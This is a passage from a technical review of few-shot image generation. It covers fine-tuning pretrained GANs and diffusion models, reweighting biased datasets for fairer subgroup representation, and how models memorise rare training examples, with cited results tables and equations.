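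## Experiments that start from a pretrained model

Pretraining adds information from images outside the small dataset, which augmentation cannot do. For example, a generator already trained on 70,000 photographs of people can continue training on 1,336 faces from museum artworks. Researchers call this second stage fine-tuning and the general approach transfer learning. The large dataset is the source and the small one is the target. Before fine-tuning, the generator can already draw eyes, shadows and symmetrical heads, so it only has to learn how painted or sculpted people differ from photographed ones.

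A simplified calculation shows how much data this can save. Suppose a model has to learn the average of images with 4,096 pixels that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Estimated from $n$ images, the average has a total squared error of $4{,}096/n$, or about 410 for 10 images. A pretrained model starts from the average of the source images instead. If fine-tuning adjusts it in only 20 directions, the error is

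$$\frac{20}{n}+B$$

where $B$ is the squared difference between source and target in all the other directions. With 10 images, fine-tuning gives the smaller error as long as $B$ is below about 408. With 10,000 images, $B$ would have to be below 0.41. A poorly matched source can therefore help a very small dataset and harm a larger one. More target images do not reduce $B$ unless fine-tuning is also free to change more directions.

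### Transfer with a few thousand images

Karras and colleagues started with a StyleGAN2 pretrained on the FFHQ faces and fine-tuned it on their five small collections, with and without ADA, their adaptive augmentation method. The table gives KID in thousandths.

| Collection | From scratch | Fine-tuned | From scratch, ADA | Fine-tuned, ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces | 35.66 | 3.16 | 2.41 | 0.81 |
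| BreCaHAD | 89.76 | 18.07 | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| AFHQ Cat | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| AFHQ Dog | 9.62 | 4.63 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| AFHQ Wild | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

For the museum faces, pretraining alone helped almost as much as augmentation alone, and the two together did better than either. Without augmentation, fine-tuned models quickly reached reasonable quality and then got worse, because the discriminator still overfitted. For breast tissue and dogs, augmented models pretrained on human faces did slightly worse than augmented models trained from scratch. These small differences may be chance, since each score is the best that a model reached during training, but the tissue result may also reflect how little faces resemble tissue.

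Karras and colleagues found that the diversity of the source dataset mattered more than its similarity to the target. A generator for FFHQ faces trained equally well starting from a less varied collection of celebrity faces or a more varied collection of dogs. A generator for cats trained well only when it started from the dogs, which were about as varied as the cats; the other sources were less diverse.

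Other experiments complicate this rule. According to Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, TGAN (2018), the first systematic study of transfer between GANs, recommended dense sources, meaning collections with many images of similar things. A generator trained on bedrooms was among its best starting points for flowers. In 2022 Grigoryev and colleagues repeated the comparison with StyleGAN2 and ADA and found that the varied ImageNet collection was a better source than dense ones. The newer networks may work better with varied sources. TGAN also found that transfer worked less well the more the target differed from the source, so similarity does matter to some extent.

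### Limiting how far the weights move

Plain fine-tuning on only a handful of images tends to destroy what the model learned from the source data. In *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a face generator on ten portraits by one painter. The weights moved far from their starting values within a few hundred steps, and the generator produced near-copies of the ten portraits.

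The simplest protection is to keep some of the weights fixed. In *Freeze the Discriminator*, Mo, Cho and Shin (2020) fixed the discriminator layers closest to the image. These layers detect features such as edges and textures, which are useful for any kind of picture, and the later layers use those features to decide whether an image is real. With about 100 images of dogs, this method, Freeze-D, lowered the best FID from 64.28 with plain fine-tuning to 61.46. Training was also more stable. By the end, FID had risen to 67.42 with plain fine-tuning but only to 61.67 with Freeze-D. Because the gain in best FID is small and the scores rest on so few real images, the results are better evidence of stability than of improved picture quality.

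Freezing can also make results worse. In a second experiment with 102 kinds of flowers, Freeze-D's best score was better than that of plain fine-tuning (24.80 against 27.05), but its final score was much worse (52.92 against 32.51). In experiments by Karras and colleagues, Freeze-D lowered KID on breast tissue from 18.07 to 6.94 without ADA and from 3.36 to 1.91 with it, but raised KID on the museum faces with ADA from 0.81 to 1.33.

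Li and colleagues used a softer limit. Their method, elastic weight consolidation or EWC, lets every weight change but charges more for changing the important ones:

$$L=L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{S,i})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN loss, $\theta_{S,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after pretraining, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, the program generates images with the pretrained model and measures the curvature of the discriminator's loss with respect to that weight.

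Suppose the loss on the ten portraits, as a function of one weight $\theta$, is $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_T)^2$ near its minimum. Setting the derivative of the loss plus the penalty to zero shows that the weight moves a fraction $1/(1+2\lambda F)$ of the way from $\theta_S$ to $\theta_T$. If $2\lambda F$ is 0.1, it moves 91 percent of the way, and if $2\lambda F$ is 10, only 9 percent. Freezing a weight is equivalent to making its penalty infinite.

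For a target collection with enough real images to compute FID, Li and colleagues varied the number of training examples and compared EWC with MineGAN, a method that first trains a small extra network to choose suitable random inputs for the pretrained generator:

| Target images | FID, MineGAN | FID, EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.57 | 84.36 |
| 10 | 86.44 | 74.87 |
| 100 | 76.23 | 67.55 |
| 1,000 | 69.20 | 62.40 |
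| 10,000 | 58.69 | 55.74 |

EWC's lead shrinks from 18 points at one image to 3 at 10,000, as expected of a method that substitutes for missing data. Part of the lead may come from the generator, since EWC used StyleGAN while MineGAN used an older design. Even with EWC, FID is much higher at ten images than at 10,000. In a separate test, people tried to pick out the generated image from a pair. EWC's images fooled them 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test measured how realistic individual images were, but not how varied the set was.

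### Traits that do not belong

A penalty on changing the weights also preserves source traits that the target lacks. In *Exploring Incompatible Knowledge Transfer in Few-shot Image Generation*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) adapted a face generator to ten pictures of cats, and some of the generated cats wore glasses. When a church generator was adapted to ten pictures of sailboats, its images had trees and buildings on the sea. They call this incompatible knowledge transfer. In the calculation above, such traits are part of $B$.

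They compared adaptation methods on ten images each, computing FID between 5,000 generated images and the whole target collection. All the models started from FFHQ faces:

| Method | Babies | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 101.58 | 64.68 | 151.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning with ADA | 97.91 | 80.16 | 162.63 |
| EWC | 79.93 | 74.61 | 158.78 |
| CDC | 69.13 | 176.21 | 170.95 |
| AdAM | 48.83 | 58.07 | 100.91 |
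| RICK | 39.39 | 53.27 | 98.71 |

CDC preserves the similarities between generated images during adaptation. This worked for babies, who vary in much the same ways as adults, but did far worse than plain fine-tuning on cats. EWC showed the same pattern less strongly, because it protects the weights that matter for drawing human faces. AdAM first measures which parts of the network matter for the target and protects those instead, and it beat plain fine-tuning on babies, cats and dogs. ADA, which had helped Karras and colleagues when they trained on thousands of images, made the results for cats and dogs worse here.

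Zhao, Du and colleagues traced the unwanted objects in the images back to individual filters, the small groups of weights that detect or draw one pattern. Trees and buildings came mostly from filters that ranked as least important for sailboats. The same filters still drew trees after fine-tuning, which was supposed to repurpose them. Training for longer did not solve the problem, because the generator began to copy the ten training images.

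The RICK method re-estimates each filter's importance at intervals during training. It freezes the most important filters, fine-tunes the middle group and permanently sets the least important to zero. Removing about 3 percent of the filters gave stable improvements, but removing too many also destroys useful knowledge.

These rankings depend on which ten images the experimenters used. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues used AdAM to adapt the same face generator to three random sets of ten cats and got FIDs of 90.0, 71.6 and 49.9. This 40-point spread is far larger than the 5-point gap between AdAM and RICK on cats, so choosing representative images may matter more than choosing among the better methods. The group also adapted the face generator to ten flowers, a much more distant target. The FID was 124.46, and some of the generated flowers had glasses or hats.

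### Three to five photographs

Most current work on adaptation starts from a text-to-image diffusion model. *DreamBooth* (2022) fine-tunes one on three to five photographs of a single subject, such as someone's dog. Each photograph gets a caption such as "a V dog", where V stands for a rare word that the model can learn to associate with this dog. After fine-tuning, a user can ask for "a V dog on a beach".

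Fine-tuning on a few photographs can damage the general concept. As *The Big Data Myth* (2023) explains, a model may learn to draw one specific person but forget what people in general look like. DreamBooth counters this with a prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning, the original model generates a set of ordinary pictures for the caption "a dog", and training then uses both kinds of image:

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_V)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t,c)-\epsilon'\rVert^2$$

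The first term is the usual diffusion loss on a noisy photograph $x_t$ of the subject with the caption $c_V$, and the second is the same loss on a noisy generated picture $x'_t$ with the general caption $c$. The second term penalizes changes in how the model depicts dogs in general.

It does not prevent the model from copying the photographs. The three to five photographs are the only training images for the caption with V, so a fully fitted model would still copy them. New poses and backgrounds appear because the two captions share one network and because training stops early.

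Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights that fine-tuning can change. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, it contains about 1.64 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 8 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 20,480 numbers, or 1.25 percent as many. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024), a project that fine-tuned image models on the heritage of South America's Gaúchos, gives lower memory use as the reason to use LoRA.

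Adjusting fewer numbers does not rule out copying. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, compresses a 512×512-pixel picture into 16,384 numbers before adding noise. The low-rank correction to a single matrix has more adjustable numbers than that, and the network has many such matrices. The low rank limits how fine-tuning can change the model, which helps to preserve what it learned in pretraining, but the corrections are still large enough to store a handful of photographs.

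Recent methods mostly recombine these parts. *Personalized Diffusion Models* (Shenaj, 2026) describes SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, as the dominant open-source base for DreamBooth and LoRA. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) learns some of the LoRA components from many people in advance, then fits only the remaining, person-specific ones to a single photograph of the target person. *ID-Booth* (2025) adds a loss that uses pictures of the target person and of other people to keep the identity consistent in generated portraits.

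*Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) drops the generated class pictures because it does not aim to preserve the general class. It uses separate rare words for the individual characters in a small collection and for their common style, then generates new characters by inserting random words. It aims to create new members of a small family, which is closer to learning a distribution than DreamBooth's new pictures of one dog.

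Chemists use the same two stages to generate molecules, which can be written as strings of characters. A network first learns from a large database of known compounds, then from the few that act on a particular protein. Some checks are easier than for images, because a program can test whether a string describes a chemically possible molecule and, after converting strings to a standard form, whether it exactly matches a training example. Only laboratory tests can show whether a new molecule has the desired effect, and no score like FID can replace them. The findings about glasses on cats and the diversity of the source may not hold for molecules.

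### Whom the source favours

If a fine-tuned model takes most of what it represents from the source, the model should work best for the groups that the source represents well. In the calculation above, $B$ is larger for a group that differs from most of the source images, and a few target images can correct only part of it.

*FLUID* (2025), a method for replacing the identity of a face in a photograph, shows examples of the problem. Its diffusion model was trained on celebrity portraits. On more varied photographs, it gave some infants adult features and sometimes shifted the faces of people from minorities towards a stereotypically White appearance. The paper shows selected failures without reporting how often they occur, and the method involves no fine-tuning. Still, the examples show how a model can default to features common in its training data when that data contains few faces like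 the one being generated.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, measured the imbalance and tried to correct it. They took a StyleGAN2 pretrained on FFHQ and fine-tuned it on a balanced set 2.5 percent as large as the source, which would be about 1,750 faces. For each attribute, they computed the fairness discrepancy against an even split. The table converts it into the approximate share of the smaller group in the output:

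| Smaller group | Pretrained | Plain fine-tuning | Full method | FID, pretrained | FID, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 43% | 44% | 45% | 9.20 | 8.81 |
| Black hair | 45% | 46% | 46% | 14.58 | 12.32 |
| Not young | 30% | 43% | 46% | 24.60 | 11.79 |
| Not smiling | 38% | 43% | 46% | 9.30 | 8.90 |
| Moustache | 23% | 43% | 48% | 19.84 | 11.66 |

Where the imbalance was large, plain fine-tuning on a balanced set accounted for most of the improvement. The full method adds two safeguards. It freezes the discriminator's two lowest layers at the start of fine-tuning and unfreezes them later, because the generator began to produce noise when they stayed frozen throughout. It also keeps an unchanged copy of the pretrained discriminator, which scores the generated images and has 40 percent of the weight in that part of the loss.

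Part of the improvement in FID comes from the better mix of groups, since Teo and colleagues scored against balanced reference images. They did not report quality, variety or copying of training images separately for each group. The study therefore shows that about 1,750 well-chosen images can largely correct each group's share of the generated images, but not that the additional older faces are as good or as varied as the younger ones. A set of ten images would include only five from each group.

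Experiments on image classifiers suggest that fine-tuning data must counteract a pretrained model's bias to reduce it. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases of pretrained classifiers tended to survive fine-tuning, even on target data without those biases. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that adjusting the composition of the target data could reduce them. On CelebA, changing the strength of a misleading correlation in the fine-tuning set from 20 to 30 percent cut the bias almost in half without lowering performance. It is uncertain whether generators respond the same way, because they have to reproduce the whole face, not only the features that separate a classifier's labels.

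Prior preservation can work against such a correction. DreamBooth's second loss term uses pictures of "a person" from the pretrained model, so if that model rarely generates older people, the loss trains the fine-tuned model to do the same. Replacing the generated pictures with a balanced set of real photographs, if one is available, would avoid this.

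## Experiments that rebalance subgroups

Fine-tuning uses the large unbalanced dataset first and then the small balanced one, while importance weighting uses both at once. Choi and colleagues developed a version of importance weighting that needs no labels on individual photographs, and most later experiments use it as a baseline.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

In their main experiment, the biased set held about 67,500 CelebA photographs, 90 percent of them of women. The reference set was half women and half men, and it was 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent as large as the biased set. The method knows which set a photograph comes from, but not whether it shows a man or a woman. It has three steps:

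1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its output $c(x)$ is the estimated probability that image $x$ comes from the reference set.
2. Turn the output into a density ratio, which becomes the weight of each biased image. Reference images get a weight of 1.
3. Train the generative model on both sets together, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

The conversion in the second step is

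$$w(x)=\gamma\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the ratio of biased to reference images in the classifier's training. At first the classifier simply assigned every image to the larger set. Choi and colleagues fixed this by showing it equal numbers from both, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 1.

The classifier gets no gender labels, but the two sets differ only in their proportions of men and women. Men make up 50 percent of the reference set and 10 percent of the biased one, so a photograph of a man comes from the reference set with probability 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and one of a woman with probability 0.5/1.4 = 0.36. The formula turns these probabilities into weights of 5 and 0.56, the same as for the older and younger faces in the running example. With these weights, the biased set has an effective sample size of about 24,300.

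Even a perfect classifier would be right only 70 percent of the time, because most photographs could come from either set. The trained classifier reached a loss of 0.605, compared with the lowest possible loss of 0.591 and 0.693 for guessing. That comparison used the largest reference set, which is the easiest case.

The generative model was a BigGAN. Choi and colleagues compared weighting with three alternatives. A model trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces. Pooling both sets with equal weights gave good faces, but most of them were women. In the third alternative, the model trained on the pooled data with a label for the source of each image, and then generated images with the "reference" label. This helped less than weighting, probably because the label says too little about what differs between the sets. The table shows how much lower the fairness discrepancy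 was with weighting, averaged over the four reference sizes:

| Biased set | Compared with pooling | Compared with a dataset label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Four groups by gender and hair colour | 32.5% | 4.4% |

They describe the loss of image quality as slight. In a simpler test, they used computer-drawn scenes in which 90 percent of the floors were the same colour. Weighting lowered the discrepancy from 0.468 to 0.002, almost perfect balance. Floor colour is easy to recognise and doesn't affect the rest of the scene, so this test is about as favourable to weighting as possible.

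### Smaller reference sets

Two other groups repeated the experiment with less reference data. Um and Suh (2023), in *A Fair Generative Model Using Le Cam Divergence*, used a reference set as small as 1 percent of the size of the biased set, or about 675 photographs. Teo and colleagues went as low as 2.5 percent. The table converts their fairness discrepancies into the approximate share of the smaller group, which should be 50 percent.

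| Reference images | Pooled | Reference only | Weighted (Um and Suh) | Weighted (Teo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,900 | 15% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| 6,750 | 11% | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| 3,375 | 10% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| 1,690 | 10% | 39% | 33% | 33% |
| 675 | 9% | 18% | 26% | not tested |

The two repetitions agree within about three points. Weighting works well with several thousand reference images, but with 675 it closes less than half of the gap.

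Um and Suh also computed FID separately for the generated men, which Choi and colleagues had not reported. The last column shows results for Um and Suh's own method.

| Reference images | Pooled | Reference only | Weighted | Um and Suh's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,900 | 12.00 | 23.81 | 20.68 | 11.48 |
| 6,750 | 12.73 | 32.31 | 25.74 | 14.50 |
| 3,375 | 13.54 | 40.07 | 30.15 | 14.64 |
| 1,690 | 13.79 | 67.70 | 30.40 | 17.16 |
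| 675 | 15.89 | 92.34 | 31.49 | 23.11 |

Weighting produced many more men, but as a set they matched real men much less well than the few men from the pooled model did. With 6,750 reference images, the share of men rose from 11 to 43 percent, but their FID doubled from 12.73 to 25.74. Weighting made the men's FID worse at every reference size. It also did poorly on women, whose FID at 6,750 images was 21.07, compared with 9.31 for Um and Suh's method.

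Um and Suh proposed a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully than the weighting. But their comparison of weighting with pooled training does not depend on that method, and the differences are large.

Their alternative gives no image a weight. It adds a second discriminator, which compares generated images only with the reference set, while the usual discriminator compares them with the biased set. The generator's training minimises a mixture of two distances,

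$$(1-\lambda)\,D_f(P_{\text{bias}},P_{\text{model}})+\lambda\,\mu\sum_x\frac{(P_{\text{ref}}(x)-P_{\text{model}}(x))^2}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)+P_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

where $D_f$ is the ordinary GAN distance, $\mu$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The sum is the Le Cam divergence. Each term in it is at most $P_{\text{ref}}(x)+P_{\text{model}}(x)$, whereas a density ratio can grow without limit when the classifier is overconfident, so a few misjudged images do less damage. With 675 reference images, men made up about 40 percent of the output. Their FID was 23.11, which is better than with weighting but still worse than the 15.89 of the pooled model. Raising $\lambda$ improves the balance and lowers the quality of both groups.

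Teo and colleagues compared weighting with their fine-tuning method, which trains first on the pooled data and then on the reference set alone. Plain fine-tuning gave almost the same overall FID as weighting with 6,750 reference images (20.00 against 20.42) and with 3,375 (22.99 against 23.01). With only 1,690 reference images, it balanced the groups better, and the smaller group's share was 41 percent, against 33 percent with weighting. The full method adds two safeguards for the discriminator, which lowered FID to 10.69 with 6,750 images but only to 20.12 with 3,375.

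### Why the weights go wrong

Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, applied the weighting to diffusion models and examined the weights. In one experiment, the biased set held 40,000 FFHQ faces, 80 percent of them women's, and the reference set held 5,000. No image in the biased set should get a weight below about 0.6, but the classifier gave more than three quarters of those images a weight below 0.01.

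The classifier had become overconfident. With few images in many dimensions, it can find some feature that separates the two sets almost perfectly, even though most images would fit in either. As a result, the generative model trains on little more than the reference set. Kim and colleagues think this is why the weighting did only slightly better in their experiments than training on the reference set alone. A GAN's discriminator fails in a similar way on a small dataset.

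Adding noise reduces the problem. Noise makes the two distributions more alike, and each image yields many different noisy versions, so the classifier has more to learn from. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier on noisy images and let the weight depend on the noise level $s$. By Bayes' rule, the correct weight for a noisy image $x$ is

$$w_s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref},s}(x)}{p_{\text{bias},s}(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim P_{\text{bias}}}\bigl[w(x_0)\mid x\bigr]$$

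which is the average weight of all the clean images $x_0$ that could have produced it. Suppose again that the biased set is 90 percent women. If a noisy image shows a man with probability $\pi$, its weight is $5\pi+0.56\,(1-\pi)$. A nearly clean picture of a man has a weight of almost 5. Pure noise has $\pi=0.1$ and a weight of exactly 1. The classifier's task is thus easy to get right at high noise, because nearly all correct weights are close to 1.

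They measured the effect on two-dimensional data with two bell-shaped clusters. The mean squared error of the estimated weights was 7.9 on clean data and 3.8 at a moderate noise level. Summed over all noise levels, the error was 39 percent of what it would be if the clean-data weights applied throughout. The accurate weights also matter most because, according to the theory of the copying denoiser, weights influence the choice of group only while the noise is high.

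### A weight that changes nothing by itself

Multiplying the diffusion loss by $w_s(x)$ does not stop the model from learning the biased distribution. The network gives one output for each noisy image $x$, and a weight that depends only on $x$ scales the loss of every possible output equally, so the best output does not change. Weights on clean images avoid this problem because they change the average over the clean images that could have produced $x$.

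Kim and colleagues therefore also shift the target. In the notation of the denoiser $D$, with training image $x_i$, their loss is proportional to

$$w_s(x)\,\bigl\lVert D(x,s)-x_i-s^2\,\nabla\log w_s(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The extra term moves the output towards images that the reference distribution makes more likely. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, giving +1 nine times the weight of −1 changed the output at $x=-0.3$ and a noise level of 1 from −0.29 to 0.66. The extra term is the difference, 0.95. At the same point with a noise level of 0.2, it is practically zero.

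An experiment with 500 reference images from CIFAR-10 confirmed the argument. The pooled model had an FID of 12.99. Noise-dependent weights alone gave 13.27, the shifted target alone 11.62, and both together 11.51. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from shifting the target rather than from giving some images more weight.

The next table gives the full results for that experiment. The biased set had 10,000 images, with a few common classes and many rare ones. FID compares the output with all 50,000 balanced images.

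| Reference images | Reference only | Pooled | Fixed weights | Noise-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.47 | 12.99 | 15.79 | 11.51 |
| 1,000 | 11.56 | 10.75 | 11.45 | 8.08 |
| 2,500 | 10.77 | 8.45 | 8.19 | 5.59 |
| 5,000 | 5.19 | 7.35 | 4.28 | 4.06 |

With 500 or 1,000 reference images, fixed weights gave worse results than no weights. The GAN version of Choi and colleagues' method failed at 500 images, with an FID of 260.32 compared with 42.09 for a GAN trained on the pooled data.

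The gains on faces were smaller. With 90 percent women in the biased set and 500 reference faces, the FID (lower is better) was 8.06 for the noise-dependent method, 8.59 for pooling and 11.68 for fixed weights. With 5,000 reference faces, it was 4.83 for the noise-dependent method, 5.75 for pooling and 5.60 for fixed weights.

Kim and colleagues also corrected an existing imbalance in CelebA, where women without black hair make up 46.5 percent of the images, and women and men with black hair only 11.5 and 12.4 percent. With 8,140 reference images, their method raised the two black-haired groups to 20.1 and 21.1 percent of the output. Fixed weights raised them to 17.1 and 18.6 percent with almost the same FID (2.43 against 2.40), so the more elaborate method matters less with this much reference data.

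Two features of the set-up make the results for small reference sets look better than they would be in practice. The classifier builds on a network already trained on other images, so it is not limited to the 500 reference images. The results reported for each method also come from the training stage with the best FID against the full balanced collection, which someone with only a small balanced set couldn't identify. There are no quality scores for each group, so a lower FID could come from a better mix of groups, better images of the rare ones, or both.

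### Quality for each group in diffusion models

*The Benefits and Risks of Transductive Approaches for AI Fairness* (2024) reports separate scores for each subgroup. It applies the weighting of Choi and colleagues to a diffusion model trained on CelebA and varies only the make-up of the reference set. When the reference set went from 90 percent women to an even split, the FID of generated men improved from 7.2 to 6.17, close to the FID of generated women. In a similar test with flowers, the FID of the rarer orchids improved from 8.9 to 8.1, while that of the more common roses stayed at 7.6.

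In this experiment, the smaller group gained and the larger one lost nothing. But both versions used weights, and a reference set that is 90 percent women gives men low weights. The comparison therefore shows that a skewed reference set harms the group it underrepresents, but not that weighting beats ordinary training.

### Changing the sampling instead

One can also rebalance during generation without changing the training. Kim and colleagues added the classifier's correction at every denoising step of the diffusion model trained on pooled CIFAR-10 data. With 500 reference images, FID improved from 12.99 to 12.55, or to 12.15 after they tuned the strength of the correction. Putting the correction into the training loss gave 11.51.

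Guidance of this kind works with an existing model, and the user can change its strength at any time. Every step needs two networks, so generating 50,000 images took about 21 minutes instead of 7.5. Guidance only steers sampling towards what the model learned about a rare group from unweighted training, so it can't improve the model's knowledge of that group.

### Rare classes with labels

If every image has a class label, the model can generate each class on request, so weights aren't needed to correct the classes' shares of the output and affect only how much training each class gets. Qin, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* on a version of CIFAR-100 whose class sizes fall exponentially, with 1 percent as many images in the rarest class as in the most common. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so class $k$, counted from 0 to 99, keeps about $500\times0.01^{k/99}$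 of them. Class 40 has about 78 images, class 62 about 28, class 94 about 6 and the last class 5. The whole set has about 10,850.

The obvious remedy is to sample every class equally often. An image from the rarest class then appears in training 100 times as often as one from the most common class, and about 22 times as often as it would without resampling. The table compares this with other methods. Recall is the share of real images that lie in the region the generated images cover, so higher recall means the generated images are more varied.

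| Training method | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 7.38 | 0.52 |
| Equal sampling of all classes | 10.50 | 0.49 |
| Sampling by the square root of class size | 9.72 | 0.47 |
| Class-balancing loss | 6.26 | 0.57 |
| ADA augmentation | 6.16 | 0.57 |
| Class-balancing loss and ADA | 5.81 | 0.57 |

Equal sampling made FID 42 percent worse, and the milder version also did harm. These results are the most direct evidence against the assumption that giving a rare class more weight helps it. If a class has only five images, training on them more often adds no variety.

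The class-balancing loss of Qin and colleagues lets rare classes borrow from common ones. For each noisy image $x_t$ with class $y$, training draws another class $y'$ at random and adds a penalty on the difference between the two noise predictions:

$$\tau\,t\,\bigl\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y')\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\tau$ is 0.001 and $t$ runs up to 1,000, so the penalty is nearly zero for clean images and strongest for noisy ones. This suits diffusion models because they form an image's general layout, which classes can share, while the noise is high. If the penalty could change both predictions freely, the network could minimize it by ignoring the class. Training therefore holds one prediction fixed while adjusting the other, and a second, weaker term does the reverse.

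FID improved fairly consistently for classes beyond number 40, and most for the rarest. Results for the common classes were more mixed. These single-class scores are only a rough guide, because each class has at most 500 real images for comparison and FID is badly biased at that sample size. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, where the rarest class should have 50 images, overall FID improved only slightly, from 5.76 to 5.46.

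The penalty also needs a distribution from which to draw $y'$. When the model trained from scratch, drawing all classes equally gave the most variety, but the Inception Score, which measures how clearly a classifier can recognise the images, dropped from 13.24 to 12.29. The drop disappeared when Qin and colleagues first trained an ordinary model on the unbalanced data and then fine-tuned it with the balanced penalty, which gave an FID of 5.85 and an Inception Score of 13.29. Teo and colleagues also fine-tuned after ordinary training, and this did better than weighting from the start. Training on all the data first and rebalancing afterwards may be the safer order, though nobody has tested the two orders across all these methods.

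### How small the small groups were

In most of these experiments, the minority group has thousands of images. The next table gives estimates of the number of real images in the smaller group, counting both the biased set and the smallest reference set with scores reported above.

| Experiment | Smaller group | Images in the biased set | Images in the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (Um and Suh) | men | 6,750 | 340 |
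| FFHQ, 90% women (Kim and colleagues) | men | 4,000 | 250 |
| FairFace (Um and Suh) | Black people | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| UTKFace (Um and Suh) | non-white people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 (Qin and colleagues) | rarest class | 50 | none |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 (Qin and colleagues) | rarest class | 5 | none |

Only the two CIFAR datasets have groups as small as the 100 older faces in the running example, and their images are 32×32 pixels. In both, the network that learns the rare classes also trains on more than 10,000 other images. None of the experiments uses a training set of only 1,000 images.

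The closest test with faces is UTKFace, a collection of portraits labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Um and Suh used about 10,000 of them, 90 percent of white people, with a balanced reference set of about 1,000:

| Method | Smaller group's share | FID of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 18% | 19.89 |
| Reference only | 49% | 83.51 |
| Weighted | 30% | 36.43 |
| Um and Suh's method | 44% | 27.24 |

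The pattern is the same as on CelebA, but balancing the groups reduces image quality more. Every method that raised the group's share also made its images worse than those of the pooled model. The shares are less certain here. The pooled model seems to generate 18 percent non-white people, although the training data contain only about 14 percent. Mistakes by the classifier that sorts the images could explain the difference, and Um and Suh note that their scores are often sensitive to that classifier.

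Teo and colleagues got better results on the same collection. With a reference set of the same relative size, their full fine-tuning method had an overall FID of 21.22, compared with 39.03 for weighting, and the groups were almost exactly balanced. They did not score the groups separately, so it is unknown whether the non-white faces improved along with the average.

### Which rare examples a model copies

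FID, recall and group shares do not detect copying, so these experiments do not show how many of the additional images are copies. Qin and colleagues saw signs of copying. For class 94, which had about 6 training images, the ordinary diffusion model produced only images very similar to its training data. For class 53, which had about 42, some images matched a training image almost exactly when they increased the guidance strength, a setting that pushes samples closer to the requested class. With the class-balancing loss, stronger guidance changed the content less drastically.

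By contrast, models trained on strings from the artificial grammar of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues copied the unusual strings last. Each symbol in this grammar expands into one of four pairs of symbols, so a string has 16 symbols after four rounds of expansion. The researchers made some strings rare by giving the four pairs in one round unequal probabilities, proportional to $1/m^{\alpha}$ for the $m$-th pair. With $\alpha=1$, the probabilities are 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent.

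They also looked for copying of parts of strings, which a count of whole copies misses. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly will sometimes produce a part that also occurs in the training set, simply by chance. If the training set contains a fraction $f$ of all valid versions of a part, and a fraction $q$ of the generated parts occur in it, the excess is

$$\lambda=\frac{q-f}{1-f}$$

For example, $f=0.2$ and $q=0.36$ give $\lambda=0.2$, as if the model copied a fifth of the time and otherwise sampled fairly. The measure counts any over-production of training examples as copying, whatever the cause.

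Datasets with more unusual strings took longer to copy as a whole. The delay was greatest when the unequal probabilities applied near the top of the grammar, where a choice determines the structure of much of the string. If the same holds for images, variety in poses or scenes would protect against copying more than variety in fine texture does.

This seems to conflict with the theory of class variance in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, which predicts that a model copies more varied classes and scarcer classes sooner. The two results concern different kinds of rarity. In the grammar, an unusual string contains parts that are rare in the whole dataset, so the network has few examples to learn them from. A scarce class of images can consist largely of parts that are common elsewhere. Cabinets, for example, have edges, corners and wood colours that occur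 in many other classes, and only the combination is rare. If this distinction is right, a model would copy photographs of older people early, as it does other scarce classes, because most of what they show also appears in photographs of younger people.

Evidence from text also casts doubt on a general rule. Several studies cited by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that rare or atypical passages were over-represented among those a language model had memorised. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* found that, in models that predict labels, the effect of a group's share of the training data depends on how separable the groups are inside the model. A class label makes that separation explicit for a generative model, but the model then has only that class's few images to learn what the label means from.

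## Case studies in medicine and in synthetic training data

Copying matters most when the training examples come from real patients. Hospitals often have only a few hundred scans of a given kind, and privacy rules restrict sharing them. Some researchers have therefore proposed training a generator on the private scans and publishing its output instead. This protects patients only if the output does not reproduce their scans.

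### Copied heart and knee scans

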